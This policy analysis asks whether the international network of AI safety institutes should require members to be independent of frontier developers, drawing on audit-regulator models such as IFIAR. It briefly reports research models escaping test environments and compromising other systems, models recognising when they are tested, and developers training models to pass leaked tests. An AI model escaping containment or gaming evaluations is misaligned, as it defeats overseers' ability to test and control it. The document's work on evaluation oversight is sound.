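AI companies are not members of the network, but they have attended its gatherings from the start. Leading developers attended the first one, in San Francisco, along with academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network. The US government had said it would invite outside experts to "portions of the event", so some sessions were presumably for members only.

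Industry representatives also came to San Diego, and their discussions with members produced a list of open questions, including how much evaluators should publish. Developers have useful knowledge about this, because a detailed report can reveal how to misuse a model, but they also have an obvious interest in the answer, because the report can embarrass them. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, on the margins of another research conference, "alongside industry leaders", in UK AISI's words, and civil society organisations.

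The network has not published attendance lists or a rule on which sessions companies may join. Members currently discuss general methods and publish the results. These omissions would matter more if members began comparing unpublished findings about a particular developer's model.

Companies have also contributed indirectly to research that the network called for. At the launch, governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content. Of this, $1 million came from the independently administered AI Safety Fund, which frontier developers and philanthropic partners support.

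### Proposals for a clearer structure

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute or an equivalent would be core members, with votes and access to all shared resources. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, which could join working groups but not vote. International organisations, universities and companies could be observers.

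This proposal deals with industry influence more directly than the others. Adan and colleagues worried that including companies might cause "real or perceived industry capture", so they would exclude companies from some discussions, such as those about the network's priorities. Companies might also have to honour their public safety commitments before becoming observers. But these safeguards cover only companies that take part under their own names. A core member would need an institute and good cybersecurity, but nobody would check whether a developer influenced that institute.

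A CSIS report suggested that new members show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and that members contributing more money and staff have a greater say. It largely assumed that the institutes were independent, describing them as free of the financial self-interest that leads people to doubt companies' own safety work. Microsoft, which develops and sells AI systems, funded the report. A capacity test would keep out institutes that could add little, but it would not keep out a capable institute that is too close to the companies it tests.

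*Safer together*, by the AI policy organisation The Future Society, calls for clear membership criteria and a secretariat that could manage admissions, among other tasks. Governments could take turns running the secretariat, or it could have a permanent home in one country or in a body such as the OECD. The paper warns of industry capture in the network's partnerships with companies, but it does not propose a test of members' independence.

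It did suggest that members might recognise one another's evaluations, so that a model tested in one country would not need the same test in the others. Accreditation bodies do something similar, but only after peer evaluation. With mutual recognition, the AI institutes' network would have much more reason to examine its members, because if one institute was lenient with a developer, the others could rely on its results.

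## Would the AI institutes pass a test like the audit regulators'?

Probably none of the AI institutes would pass in full today. IFIAR's members must be independent of the audit profession and responsible for recurring inspections of audit firms. An equivalent test for the AI institutes' network would replace the audit profession with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The British, American and Singaporean institutes would probably meet the independence requirement, but they would fail the inspection requirement because they have no inspection powers. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, comes closest to meeting both.

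The borrowed test would also not cover developers' most important leverage over the institutes. Most institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to supply it, and the developer can refuse next time.

### Four institutes compared

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs it | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department | European Commission | A university centre designated by the government |
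| Who pays for it | Taxpayers, through the ministry | Congress, through the department's budget | EU budget | Mainly public research money |
| Does it oversee developers? | No | No | Yes, if they supply general-purpose models in the EU | No |
| Rules on staff who come from or leave for developers | Civil service rules | Federal ethics law | EU staff regulations | The host university's rules |
| Terms of access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements; White House testing framework not published | Legal power to demand access | Voluntary, or models anyone can download |
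| IFIAR's independence indicators | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| IFIAR's inspection condition | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |

The staff rules in the table are each body's general ones, and an institute may have stricter rules of its own. By November 2026 the American body had changed its name again, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

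Singapore's institute differs most from an audit regulator. In 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national AI institute. Two public bodies had launched the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. IFIAR does not admit university departments, so an equivalent body in audit would be ineligible whether or not it was independent. Anyone reviewing the centre's independence would also have to look beyond its own accounts, because a developer might pay for research elsewhere in the university.

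### Independence without a board

One indicator in IFIAR's 2013 charter is a governing body made up mostly of non-practitioners. The British and American institutes each have a director who works within a government department and answers to its political head, but neither has an equivalent of the PCAOB's board.

A reviewer could treat the minister as the institute's governing body. The institute would then pass as long as the minister did not work for a developer, which is a weak test. If the reviewer instead treated the director as the governing body, a single appointment would decide the result. An institute run by a career official would pass, but it would fail if a minister replaced that official with someone who had left a developer the month before.

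The institutes would do worse on political independence, which IFIAR does not require. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, a name he thought better reflected its focus on risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. The American centre renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In November 2026 PBS News reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A network would find such informal influence hard to detect because it doesn't change an institute's founding documents.

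The AI Office has some protection from national governments, because the EU's treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from those governments. But the office works for the commissioners, who are politicians too.

Political control matters to a test of independence from industry because the governments in control also want their AI companies to succeed. The American centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, and its agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements as well as inform the government. The AI Office promotes the use of AI in Europe alongside its enforcement work. Neither role amounts to capture, but an official who has to keep developers co-operative and also report flaws in their models may find that the two duties conflict.

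Ministerial control at least makes someone answerable to a legislature, though that accountability may not work smoothly. The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave governments a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". In September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting it requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

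### Public money and private contributions

The charter's other indicator is funding free of undue influence by the profession. All four bodies rely mainly on public money, so they would probably pass. The US Commerce Department's funding for 2027, for example, again depends on Congress, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* sets out.

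Public funding can still be insecure. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration has much more freedom to redirect or close the centre. IFIAR calls for stable and sufficient funding only in its Core Principles, so its membership test would not detect this insecurity.

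Developers also contribute to some research connected to the institutes. The UK institute supports research through the Alignment Project, which Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described as a consortium distributing up to £27 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its backers when it launched in July 2025. The money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's own testers, so it probably gives the companies little influence over evaluations. Reviewers would still want to know how much of it comes from developers and whether developers help choose the projects.

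A developer can also support an institute without giving it money. Suppose an evaluation uses £300,000 of model access at list prices and the developer waives the charge. An institute that ran ten such evaluations a year would receive £3 million in free services, which might not appear as income in its accounts. If the developer began to charge, the institute would have to cut its testing or find the money elsewhere. IFIAR's indicator refers only to funding, so a reviewer could easily miss this dependence.

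### Staff from the companies they test

Many people with the skills to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute to lead its research. A ban on hiring such people would make an institute less independent in one respect, because it would have to rely more on developers' explanations of their own models.

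The cooling-off period in IFIAR's 2013 charter applies only to the governing body, so it would rarely affect the people who run the tests. They must still follow their governments' general conflict-of-interest rules. US federal employees normally may not work on a specific matter involving a company that employed them within the past year, unless their agency permits it. It can also be a crime for them to work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job.

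The American rules on leaving government are narrower. Former officials may not represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, but they can usually join the company. An evaluator could therefore test a model in March and join its developer in April, as long as someone else dealt with the government about that test.

British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave. EU officials must notify the Commission of jobs they plan to take in the same period. If a job relates to an official's last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. Both sets of rules give the authorities discretion, so a network would learn more from how often they block jobs than from the text of the rules.

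The risk resembles the one at the PCAOB, where a departing inspector took a confidential list of planned inspections to KPMG. An evaluator who moves to a developer may know unpublished test questions and the weaknesses testers look for. The developer could then train its next model to do well on those tests without making it safer. A year's wait before such a move might be enough to protect a particular test, because institutes have to replace tests often as models improve, but it would do less to remove the temptation to please a future employer.

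Rules for an institute's employees also do not cover influential people elsewhere in government. The House of Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained of "a clear conflict of interest" when Matt Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Clifford had previously advised the prime minister on AI. ARIA is separate from the AI Security Institute, so even a strict review of the institute's staff would not have covered his role at Anthropic.

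### Testing without the power to inspect

Most institutes would clearly fail IFIAR's inspection condition. The British and American institutes, for example, cannot order a company to do anything.

In July 2025, an MP asked whether the UK institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The question came up again in June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a House of Lords exchange on national security. A peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before their public launch, but that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

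If the peer's account is right, the institute did its technical work independently but could not make the company act on it. IFIAR's test judges independence and the power to make companies act in one decision, but for AI institutes it would help to judge them separately.

The United States has also kept its arrangements voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a 30-day window in which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order did not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

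The EU AI Office is the exception. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, these powers probably do not amount to recurring inspection. The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, or when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, but the Act does not require it to examine every developer at fixed intervals. If IFIAR's rules applied, the office might still qualify for Associate status, which does not require recurring inspections. The British and American institutes would not qualify even for that, because they lack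 legal authority over developers.

They do test models regularly, however. The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A network that applied IFIAR's inspection condition literally would reject two of the world's most experienced testers and might admit a new regulator that had never tested a model.

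### Access that a company can withdraw

Audit regulators can usually count on access to a firm's files. A firm that refuses the PCAOB access can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit companies on US public markets. A developer that refuses to supply a model to the UK institute may get bad publicity but faces no legal penalty.

A developer can influence an evaluation without having anyone on the institute's staff or funding its work. The developer decides whether to supply the model, how long before launch to supply it, and whether to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. It can also withhold records of the model's reasoning or of what went wrong in the developer's own tests.

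These decisions need not look like retaliation. Suppose an institute spends three weeks testing a model and publishes a critical report. When the next model is ready, the developer offers three days and blames a tight launch schedule. The institute cannot prove that the report was the reason, and it will have less to publish. Staff who expect this have a motive to soften the first report, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

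IFIAR's voluntary Core Principles come closer to addressing this problem than its charter does. They define independence as the ability to carry out regulatory work, and to make and enforce decisions, without interference from those regulated. An institute that has to stop work when a company withdraws its model lacks that ability, even if its board and funding are free of industry ties.

Some evidence suggests that limited access already weakens testing. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a publication on models that can recognise when they are being tested, says that outside evaluators, including the American centre, lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. This does not show that developers limit access to influence results, since they may be short of staff, in a hurry to launch, or worried that a model will leak.

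The terms of access are also partly secret. The White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also reported that many details of the process were confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable when the tests involve classified information, but a foreign institute that wanted to rely on American results would need to know, for example, whether a company could end a test early.

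A company's home government can also interfere with access. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An institute with excellent relations with a developer could still lose access because of another government's decision. American audit inspectors long faced a similar obstacle in mainland China.

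Developers also depend on the institutes. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that developers need for some tests, and the American agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Developers frequently supply the centre with models that have reduced safeguards or none. A favourable result from a government also carries more weight with customers than a company's own assurance. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they have chosen. This overlooks the government institutes, but companies that grant access voluntarily can also partly choose which institutes test their models.

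These shared interests make a sudden, complete withdrawal of access unlikely. They give less protection against small reductions in access, which do a developer very little harm. They may also protect smaller institutes less, since a developer that wants the approval of the US or UK government may not need that of Kenya's.

Legal powers would reduce this dependence but not eliminate it, because an authority has to know what to ask for. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had escaped their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. The EU AI Office could demand documents about such an incident, but only after it had learned of the incident or suspected it.

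### An evaluation of OpenAI's models

The UK institute's tests of three OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, show how much access a company may grant voluntarily. The institute built a simulated corporate network to test whether a model could break into it without human help. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

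The institute ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. It presumably needed OpenAI's help, because ordinary users cannot switch the safeguards off. With the safeguards on, a model might have refused the task, and a low score would have revealed little about what the model could do. The quality of the evaluation therefore depended on help that OpenAI did not have to give under British law.

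The AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on its own website and named its own cyber team as the author. That is a good sign, but it does not show who had the final say over the report. The abstract does not mention the terms of access or whether OpenAI could check a draft, ask for cuts or delay publication. It would be reasonable for the company to briefly check a draft for trade secrets or details that could help attackers, but not to veto the conclusions.

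The findings themselves are weak evidence of independence. A developer may not mind a government report that its newest model is exceptionally capable, even if the report alarms anyone who has to defend a computer network. A published finding that a company's safeguards are easy to defeat would be stronger evidence, because the company would have a clearer interest in suppressing it.

These tests also suggest that OpenAI was still co-operating with the UK institute after the White House's intervention in September. They do not show whether American officials had reviewed the models first. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future, and readers would benefit from knowing if any company declined.

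### A translated test

A membership test for AI institutes could keep IFIAR's questions about who decides and who pays, require regular testing instead of inspections, and add criteria on access and publication. An applicant could show that it meets each criterion with a document it already has or could easily produce.

| Criterion | Document the applicant could supply |
|---|---|
| The institute is a public body, or acts for one, and tests or studies advanced AI in the public interest | Founding law, decree or ministerial order |
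| Nobody who decides what to test or publish works for a frontier developer, owns shares in one, or has left one within a set period | List of decision-makers with their past jobs and declarations of interests |
| Developers cannot set, reduce or withhold the institute's funding | Audited accounts, with a register of free model use, computing and other gifts |
| Staff do not test a recent employer's models, and they report any job talks with a developer | Staff code, with yearly figures on moves to and from developers |
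| The institute tests models regularly | List of evaluations completed in the past two years |
| A law or written agreement sets out what access the institute gets and how a developer can end it | The law, or the agreements with commercial secrets removed |
| The institute has the final say on its findings, and a developer can comment only on security and trade secrets within a fixed time | Publication policy and the matching clause in each agreement |
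| The institute can disclose that a developer refused or restricted access | Log of access requests, with dates and outcomes |
| Ministers and other officials cannot change a technical finding to help a developer | Written delegation of authority to the director |

The last criterion requires less than full political independence. A minister could still set the institute's budget and priorities, for example by telling it to work on cyber-attacks instead of bias, but could not remove a finding because a company had complained. Most institutes could meet this criterion without leaving their ministries, although a written delegation of authority would not prevent informal pressure, such as a phone call.

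The criterion on past jobs needs to specify how long someone must have been out of industry. The PCAOB's five years would be a very long time in AI, and few experienced people would qualify. A network might require one or two years for the person who signs off reports and let other staff start at once, provided they did not test their former employer's models. Even that restriction would be difficult for an institute with only four testers if three of them came from the same company.

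Companies may object to sharing their access agreements, and some agreements may be classified. An institute could instead let two reviewers from other members read the relevant clauses in its own offices. This would work for a clause on publication, which contains few secrets. Reviewers from a government that competes with the institute's own over AI might still be refused entry.

The access log would probably be the most useful document on the list, because it records conduct as well as rules. If a developer had given the applicant 20 days with each of three models and then 4 days with the next, reviewers could ask why and compare the applicant's log with those of other members. A developer that was short of time would probably have cut everyone's access, so a cut to the applicant's alone could suggest that the developer was punishing it for a critical report.

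## Should the AI institutes' network adopt an independence condition, and in what form?

The network should probably not make independence a condition of entry yet. It shares little confidential information, some members might fail an independence test, and the others could not easily do without them. A better first step would be for every institute to publicly disclose its ties to developers. Members could then set a test for institutes that want to exchange confidential findings or have others rely on their results.

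No government or research group seems to have proposed an independence condition for this network. Adan and colleagues call for clearer membership rules and warn about industry capture, as does *Safer together*, but neither proposes testing members for it. The arguments for and against a condition therefore have to come mostly from related proposals and the experience of other networks.

### What a condition could achieve

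The clearest benefit of an independence condition would be to protect what members tell one another. Suppose an institute finds a way round a model's safeguards and tells the other nine members before the developer has fixed the problem. If the developer had influence over one of the nine, it could learn how the institute found the flaw and train its next model to pass that test. A rival developer with similar influence could use the flaw to win customers. Adan and colleagues want institutes to share some of their results, to avoid duplicating work and to inform institutes that cannot get access to models themselves. For now, though, members mostly discuss general methods and exchange sensitive material in pairs, so a condition would not yet protect much.

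An independence condition could also help institutes refuse a developer's terms. Suppose a developer asks three institutes for the right to approve their reports. Each may fear that if it refuses, the developer will take its model to the other two. If any institute that agreed would lose its standing in the network, each can refuse and expect the others to do the same. The developer must then accept an evaluation it does not control or go without one.

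This works only if the developer wants the evaluation. Adan and colleagues suggest that companies share information with the American and British governments largely because the companies are based there and feel pressure from those governments. A small institute elsewhere might follow the rule and get no models to evaluate.

Governments now designing institutes could use the criteria as a template, as Hong Kong's government did with IFIAR's. Germany is setting up an institute, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten backs a Dutch one. A rule on conflicts of interest is much easier to put in a founding decree than to impose later on an institute with staff and contracts. The cases of Hong Kong and India suggest that the wish to join a network adds only a little weight to a reform that officials already want,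 but this reform might take only a few paragraphs of a founding decree.

Finally, a test would help a sound institute answer its critics. Adan and colleagues note that people sometimes accuse the institutes of being too close to AI companies. The concern has some basis. According to CSIS, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon joined a research consortium attached to the American institute, alongside some 200 other organisations. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter urging Congress to authorise the institute in law. Companies can have honest reasons to want a government tester, since its results may reassure their customers. But an institute that owes part of its political survival to the companies it tests may hesitate to anger them.

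### Objections and replies

The network has ten members and few formal rules, so a membership test may be premature. Adan and colleagues warn that when a network formalises its structure, some participants' new status may not match their expectations. An institute given second-class status might stop contributing to joint tests.

However, ten members can agree on a rule more easily than fifty, and they have less to lose from it now than they will later. IFIAR also set its condition early, but its founders already had their own audit regulators, whereas some AI institutes would be voting for a condition without knowing whether they could meet it.

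A more serious objection is that the network could lose the countries where frontier developers are based. CSIS noted in 2024 that almost all the companies training models above the EU's threshold for its strictest rules were American. The American centre might fail an independence test because its terms of access are partly secret. If the US government refused to show those terms to reviewers, the network would have to exclude the centre or waive the rule, and a waiver would suggest that the rule applied only to weaker members.

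The United States also has reasons to stay. CSIS advised it to keep leading the network because the practices that members develop will mainly affect American companies. The network could also adopt a condition without expelling any member. IOSCO, for example, let ordinary members that had not signed its agreement keep their status, although it took away some of their privileges.

Institutes also need people and models from industry. The staffing problem is manageable if the rule limits who approves a report and who tests which company's models, but still lets institutes hire from developers.

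The worry about access is harder to answer. Adan and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to make voluntary agreements if they know that institutes will share the results more widely. CSIS is more hopeful, and draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly and advertise their ratings, because safety helps sell cars. AI developers might also accept an evaluator they cannot control if customers trusted its results more. But the road safety agency can also order recalls, and anyone can buy a car once it is on sale, whereas an institute that wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the developer for it.

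The remaining objection is that a test done on paper could make a weak institute look trustworthy. The PCAOB's leaks show that an authority can pass such a test and still have serious problems. A government could announce that the network had certified its institute, and developers could cite that institute's reports as independent.

People already assume, without any test, that the institutes are independent. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), for example, offers companies "independent evaluation" by the British institute. The network could reduce the risk of giving an institute credibility it hasn't earned by publishing what its reviewers checked and found, instead of just declaring the institute independent. It could also ask for records of conduct, such as a log of requests for access.

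### Five possible designs

The network could apply an independence condition in at least five ways. The details in the table are suggestions, because no existing network uses any of these designs in exactly this form.

| Design | Who judges | Evidence | What an institute loses if it fails | Existing members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict entry test | All members, by vote | Laws, staff rules, accounts and access agreements | Membership | Pass within two years or leave |
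| Open membership with a tested inner tier | Reviewers from other institutes, with an outsider | The same documents, a log of access and a visit | Confidential findings, and recognition of its results by others | Keep their seats but must apply for the tier |
| Public list of members committed to reform | Reviewers from other institutes | Questionnaire, copies of the rules and a letter of commitment | Full status until it makes the change | Go on the list if they fall short |
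| Published self-declarations | Legislators, journalists and other institutes | The institute's own figures and documents | Nothing formal, though it may face criticism | All publish by the same date |
| Outside assessment | Assessors from a separate organisation | Documents, interviews and observed evaluations | Whatever the network attaches to the result | Receive visits in rotation |

The strict entry test is the simplest to explain. But if the network decides by consensus, any member could block it, so the ten members would probably agree only on a test that they could all pass or that exempted them. Exclusion would also do little harm to institutes that have separate agreements with other institutes, and more harm to new ones, which have more to learn.

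The inner tier would apply the test where a captured institute could do the most damage. Membership would depend on independence, unlike in the tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed. The tier would also have to offer enough to make applying worthwhile. Members could begin by sharing unpublished findings about safeguards. Later they might agree to rely on one another's evaluations, which would spare developers repeated tests and give them a reason to let institutes share results. Two institutes that admitted each other would convince nobody, so the panels judging the first entrants would need to include outsiders.

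IOSCO's Appendix B is a good model for institutes that fall short. IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions* encourages members to apply even if they know their laws are inadequate. But without a deadline or a requirement to publish names, a member could stay on the list for years without outsiders noticing. The AI institutes' network would do better to publish the list and set a limit of, say, two years. A deadline seems to have helped with Nigeria, although Nigeria had much more to lose than an institute would.

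Self-declarations would be the quickest to introduce, since an institute can publish one without anyone else's agreement. A captured institute is unlikely to admit it, so institutes should declare facts instead of opinions, such as how many testers left to work for developers in the past year and how long developers had to comment on drafts. If nine institutes gave developers ten days and the tenth gave them three months, a legislator could ask why. An official would also take a greater risk by publishing a false figure than by staying silent.

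Outside assessment would produce the best evidence if the network could find suitable assessors. They would have to understand AI evaluations, hold security clearance and have no recent ties to a developer or to the institute under review. Few people can meet all these requirements. It also matters which organisation employs them. *Safer together* compares possible hosts for the network's secretariat, and much of the comparison applies to assessors. A single host country could seem biased, a rotating host would lose experience at each handover, and an organisation such as the OECD would have more credibility but might work slowly.

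The workload looks manageable. If four assessors spent a week at each of ten institutes, the work would total 40 person-weeks. Over a three-year cycle, that is about 13 person-weeks a year, or a quarter of one person's time.

The designs can also be combined. An institute's declaration could serve as its application to the inner tier, an outside assessor could sit on each panel, and institutes that failed could go on the public list.

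### Three invented applicants

Suppose the network adopts this combination. Each panel has two officials from other institutes and one outside assessor. It reads the documents, visits the applicant for two days, sends it a draft report and allows four weeks for a reply. The institutes already in the tier then decide by a two-thirds majority and publish their reasons. The criteria are those of the translated IFIAR test, with a one-year cooling-off period for anyone who approves reports. Three hypothetical institutes, Alder, Birch and Cedar, apply.

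Alder is part of a science ministry and has completed 12 evaluations in two years. Its director came from a university. Three developers give it access to their models under agreements that allow the developers ten working days to comment on security and trade secrets. They have also given it free model use worth £400,000, which is under 3 percent of its yearly budget of £15 million. Alder shows that it could pay for the access itself.

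During the visit, the panel compares two published reports with the drafts that Alder sent to the developers. Alder had cut a paragraph from one report at the developer's request. The paragraph gave step-by-step instructions for defeating the model's safeguards, but the published report still concludes that the safeguards fail. The panel accepts the cut, and Alder passes the review. It can now receive confidential findings, and it faces another review after three years, or sooner if it signs an access agreement on different terms.

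Birch has good access agreements and a sound record, but no cooling-off rule. Nobody who currently approves its reports has worked for a developer in the past five years. Birch argues that the panel should judge it by its conduct, which has been faultless. The panel replies that the government could appoint a developer's former head of policy next week and let that person approve a report on that developer's model the same day. The panel puts Birch on the public list. Birch stays in the network and keeps working on shared methods, but does not receive confidential findings.

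The minister can fix this without a new law by issuing a staff code that includes the one-year rule and stops testers from working on a former employer's models. Four of Birch's six testers came from the same company, so the code leaves only two to test that company's models. Birch arranges to borrow two testers from Alder when it needs them. Four months after its first application, Birch sends the panel the new code and confirms that its other answers are still correct. The tier's members then admit it.

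Cedar has the best staff rules of the three and takes no money from industry. It has completed 15 evaluations, three of them on models from one large developer. Under its agreement with that developer, Cedar may publish only with the developer's written consent. Cedar points out that the developer has never refused consent, and says that without the clause Cedar would get no access.

The panel is still concerned that Cedar may have softened its drafts to get consent, so it asks to see them. One early draft states that the safeguards failed in 14 of 20 attempts, while the published report states that they "could be strengthened". Cedar fails the criterion that an institute must have the final say on its findings, a problem that IFIAR's 2013 indicators would have missed.

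Cedar now asks the developer to replace the consent clause with a ten-day comment period. If the developer values Cedar's evaluations, or knows that Alder and Birch would refuse the same clause, it may agree. If it declines, Cedar can keep the clause and stay outside the tier, or give up testing that company's models. If Cedar stopped testing, the public would lose its reports, which can contain useful information even when the company has approved them. But the other institutes would be unwise to rely on such a report instead of testing the model themselves.

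The panel could also consider a partial pass, which would let other members rely on Cedar's 12 reports on companies other than the large developer. Cedar should still not receive confidential findings about that developer, because Cedar depends on the company's goodwill and would have a reason to warn it.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

A government that puts little value on confidential findings will not mind losing them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much stronger incentive. Under its plan, a new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and their systems of regulation, instead of companies or individual AI projects.

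The organisation would work with national regulators to set minimum standards. It would certify countries that had adopted these standards in law and could reliably enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

The organisation could strengthen the scheme by certifying only countries that had written these trade restrictions into their own laws. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the trouble and expense to others. Punishment would then be the default, and a government would have to change its own law to spare an uncertified country.

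Trager and colleagues draw on existing arrangements in other industries. The US aviation regulator checks whether foreign authorities meet international safety standards, and it can stop a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, assesses whether countries have rules and whether those rules work in practice. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether this increase in compliance has reduced money laundering.

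The paper does not list independence from AI companies among the standards for certification, and it discusses industry capture mainly as a danger for the bodies that write standards. One of its examples is the Forest Stewardship Council, where environmental, social and economic groups have equal voting power. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. A check on enforcement would still expose some captured regulators, because an authority that had never penalised a company would struggle to show that it could enforce the rules, even if its board was formally independent.

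The proposal would also help countries with few experts. At a government's request, the organisation could monitor companies in that country and leave penalties to the government. Its inspectors might be less exposed than local officials to pressure from a large local employer.

The AI institutes could not easily adopt this scheme. It depends on countries having regulators with legal powers, and most institutes lack such powers. A government would also fight an unfavourable finding much harder if the penalty were an import ban rather than the loss of a seat at meetings, and the organisation might hesitate to fail a country with a large market. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key country left, others might stop requiring enforcement.

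They also consider a smaller club of aligned countries, which would be quicker to set up and whose members would share information more readily. But countries outside it would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. The inner tier described above would have similar strengths and weaknesses, although any member that passed the test could join it.

### Independence in the 2026 initiatives

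Three years after that proposal, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called on UN members to consider something similar, a new body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China or the United Kingdom. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) justifies the call by citing AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards.

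The call is for mandatory testing before release and for assessment by qualified external experts with enough access to judge the risks. The demand for access addresses one of the main weaknesses of voluntary testing. The word "external" is less helpful, because it excludes a developer's own staff but could include a consultancy that earns most of its income from that developer.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" but does not define independence. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, promise to support qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer with an agreement like Cedar's could argue that its veto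 over publication was an existing arrangement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

The declaration recognises that the AI institutes' network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare, and the signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. Each entry in the repository could state who paid for the evaluation, how long the evaluator had with the model and whether the developer could change the report. Much of the information in a self-declaration would then appear alongside the results it concerns. Only four of the network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed, so the other six would have to agree separately.

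Britain hopes to turn its own plan into a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 in 2027. One of the plan's four aims is for independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office does not explain what would make an expert independent, or whether the term covers government institutes as well as private evaluators. Its account does show how closely the British institute works with ministers. The prime minister asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. He wanted more openness, but the same closeness could allow a minister to discourage publication.

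The British institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could include a definition of an independent evaluator, with rules on publication and conflicts of interest. The prime minister has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, some of which may come to rely on British tests because they have no institute of their own. The institute would be writing a definition that applied to itself, so those countries should ask an outsider to check whether its agreements with developers meet that definition.
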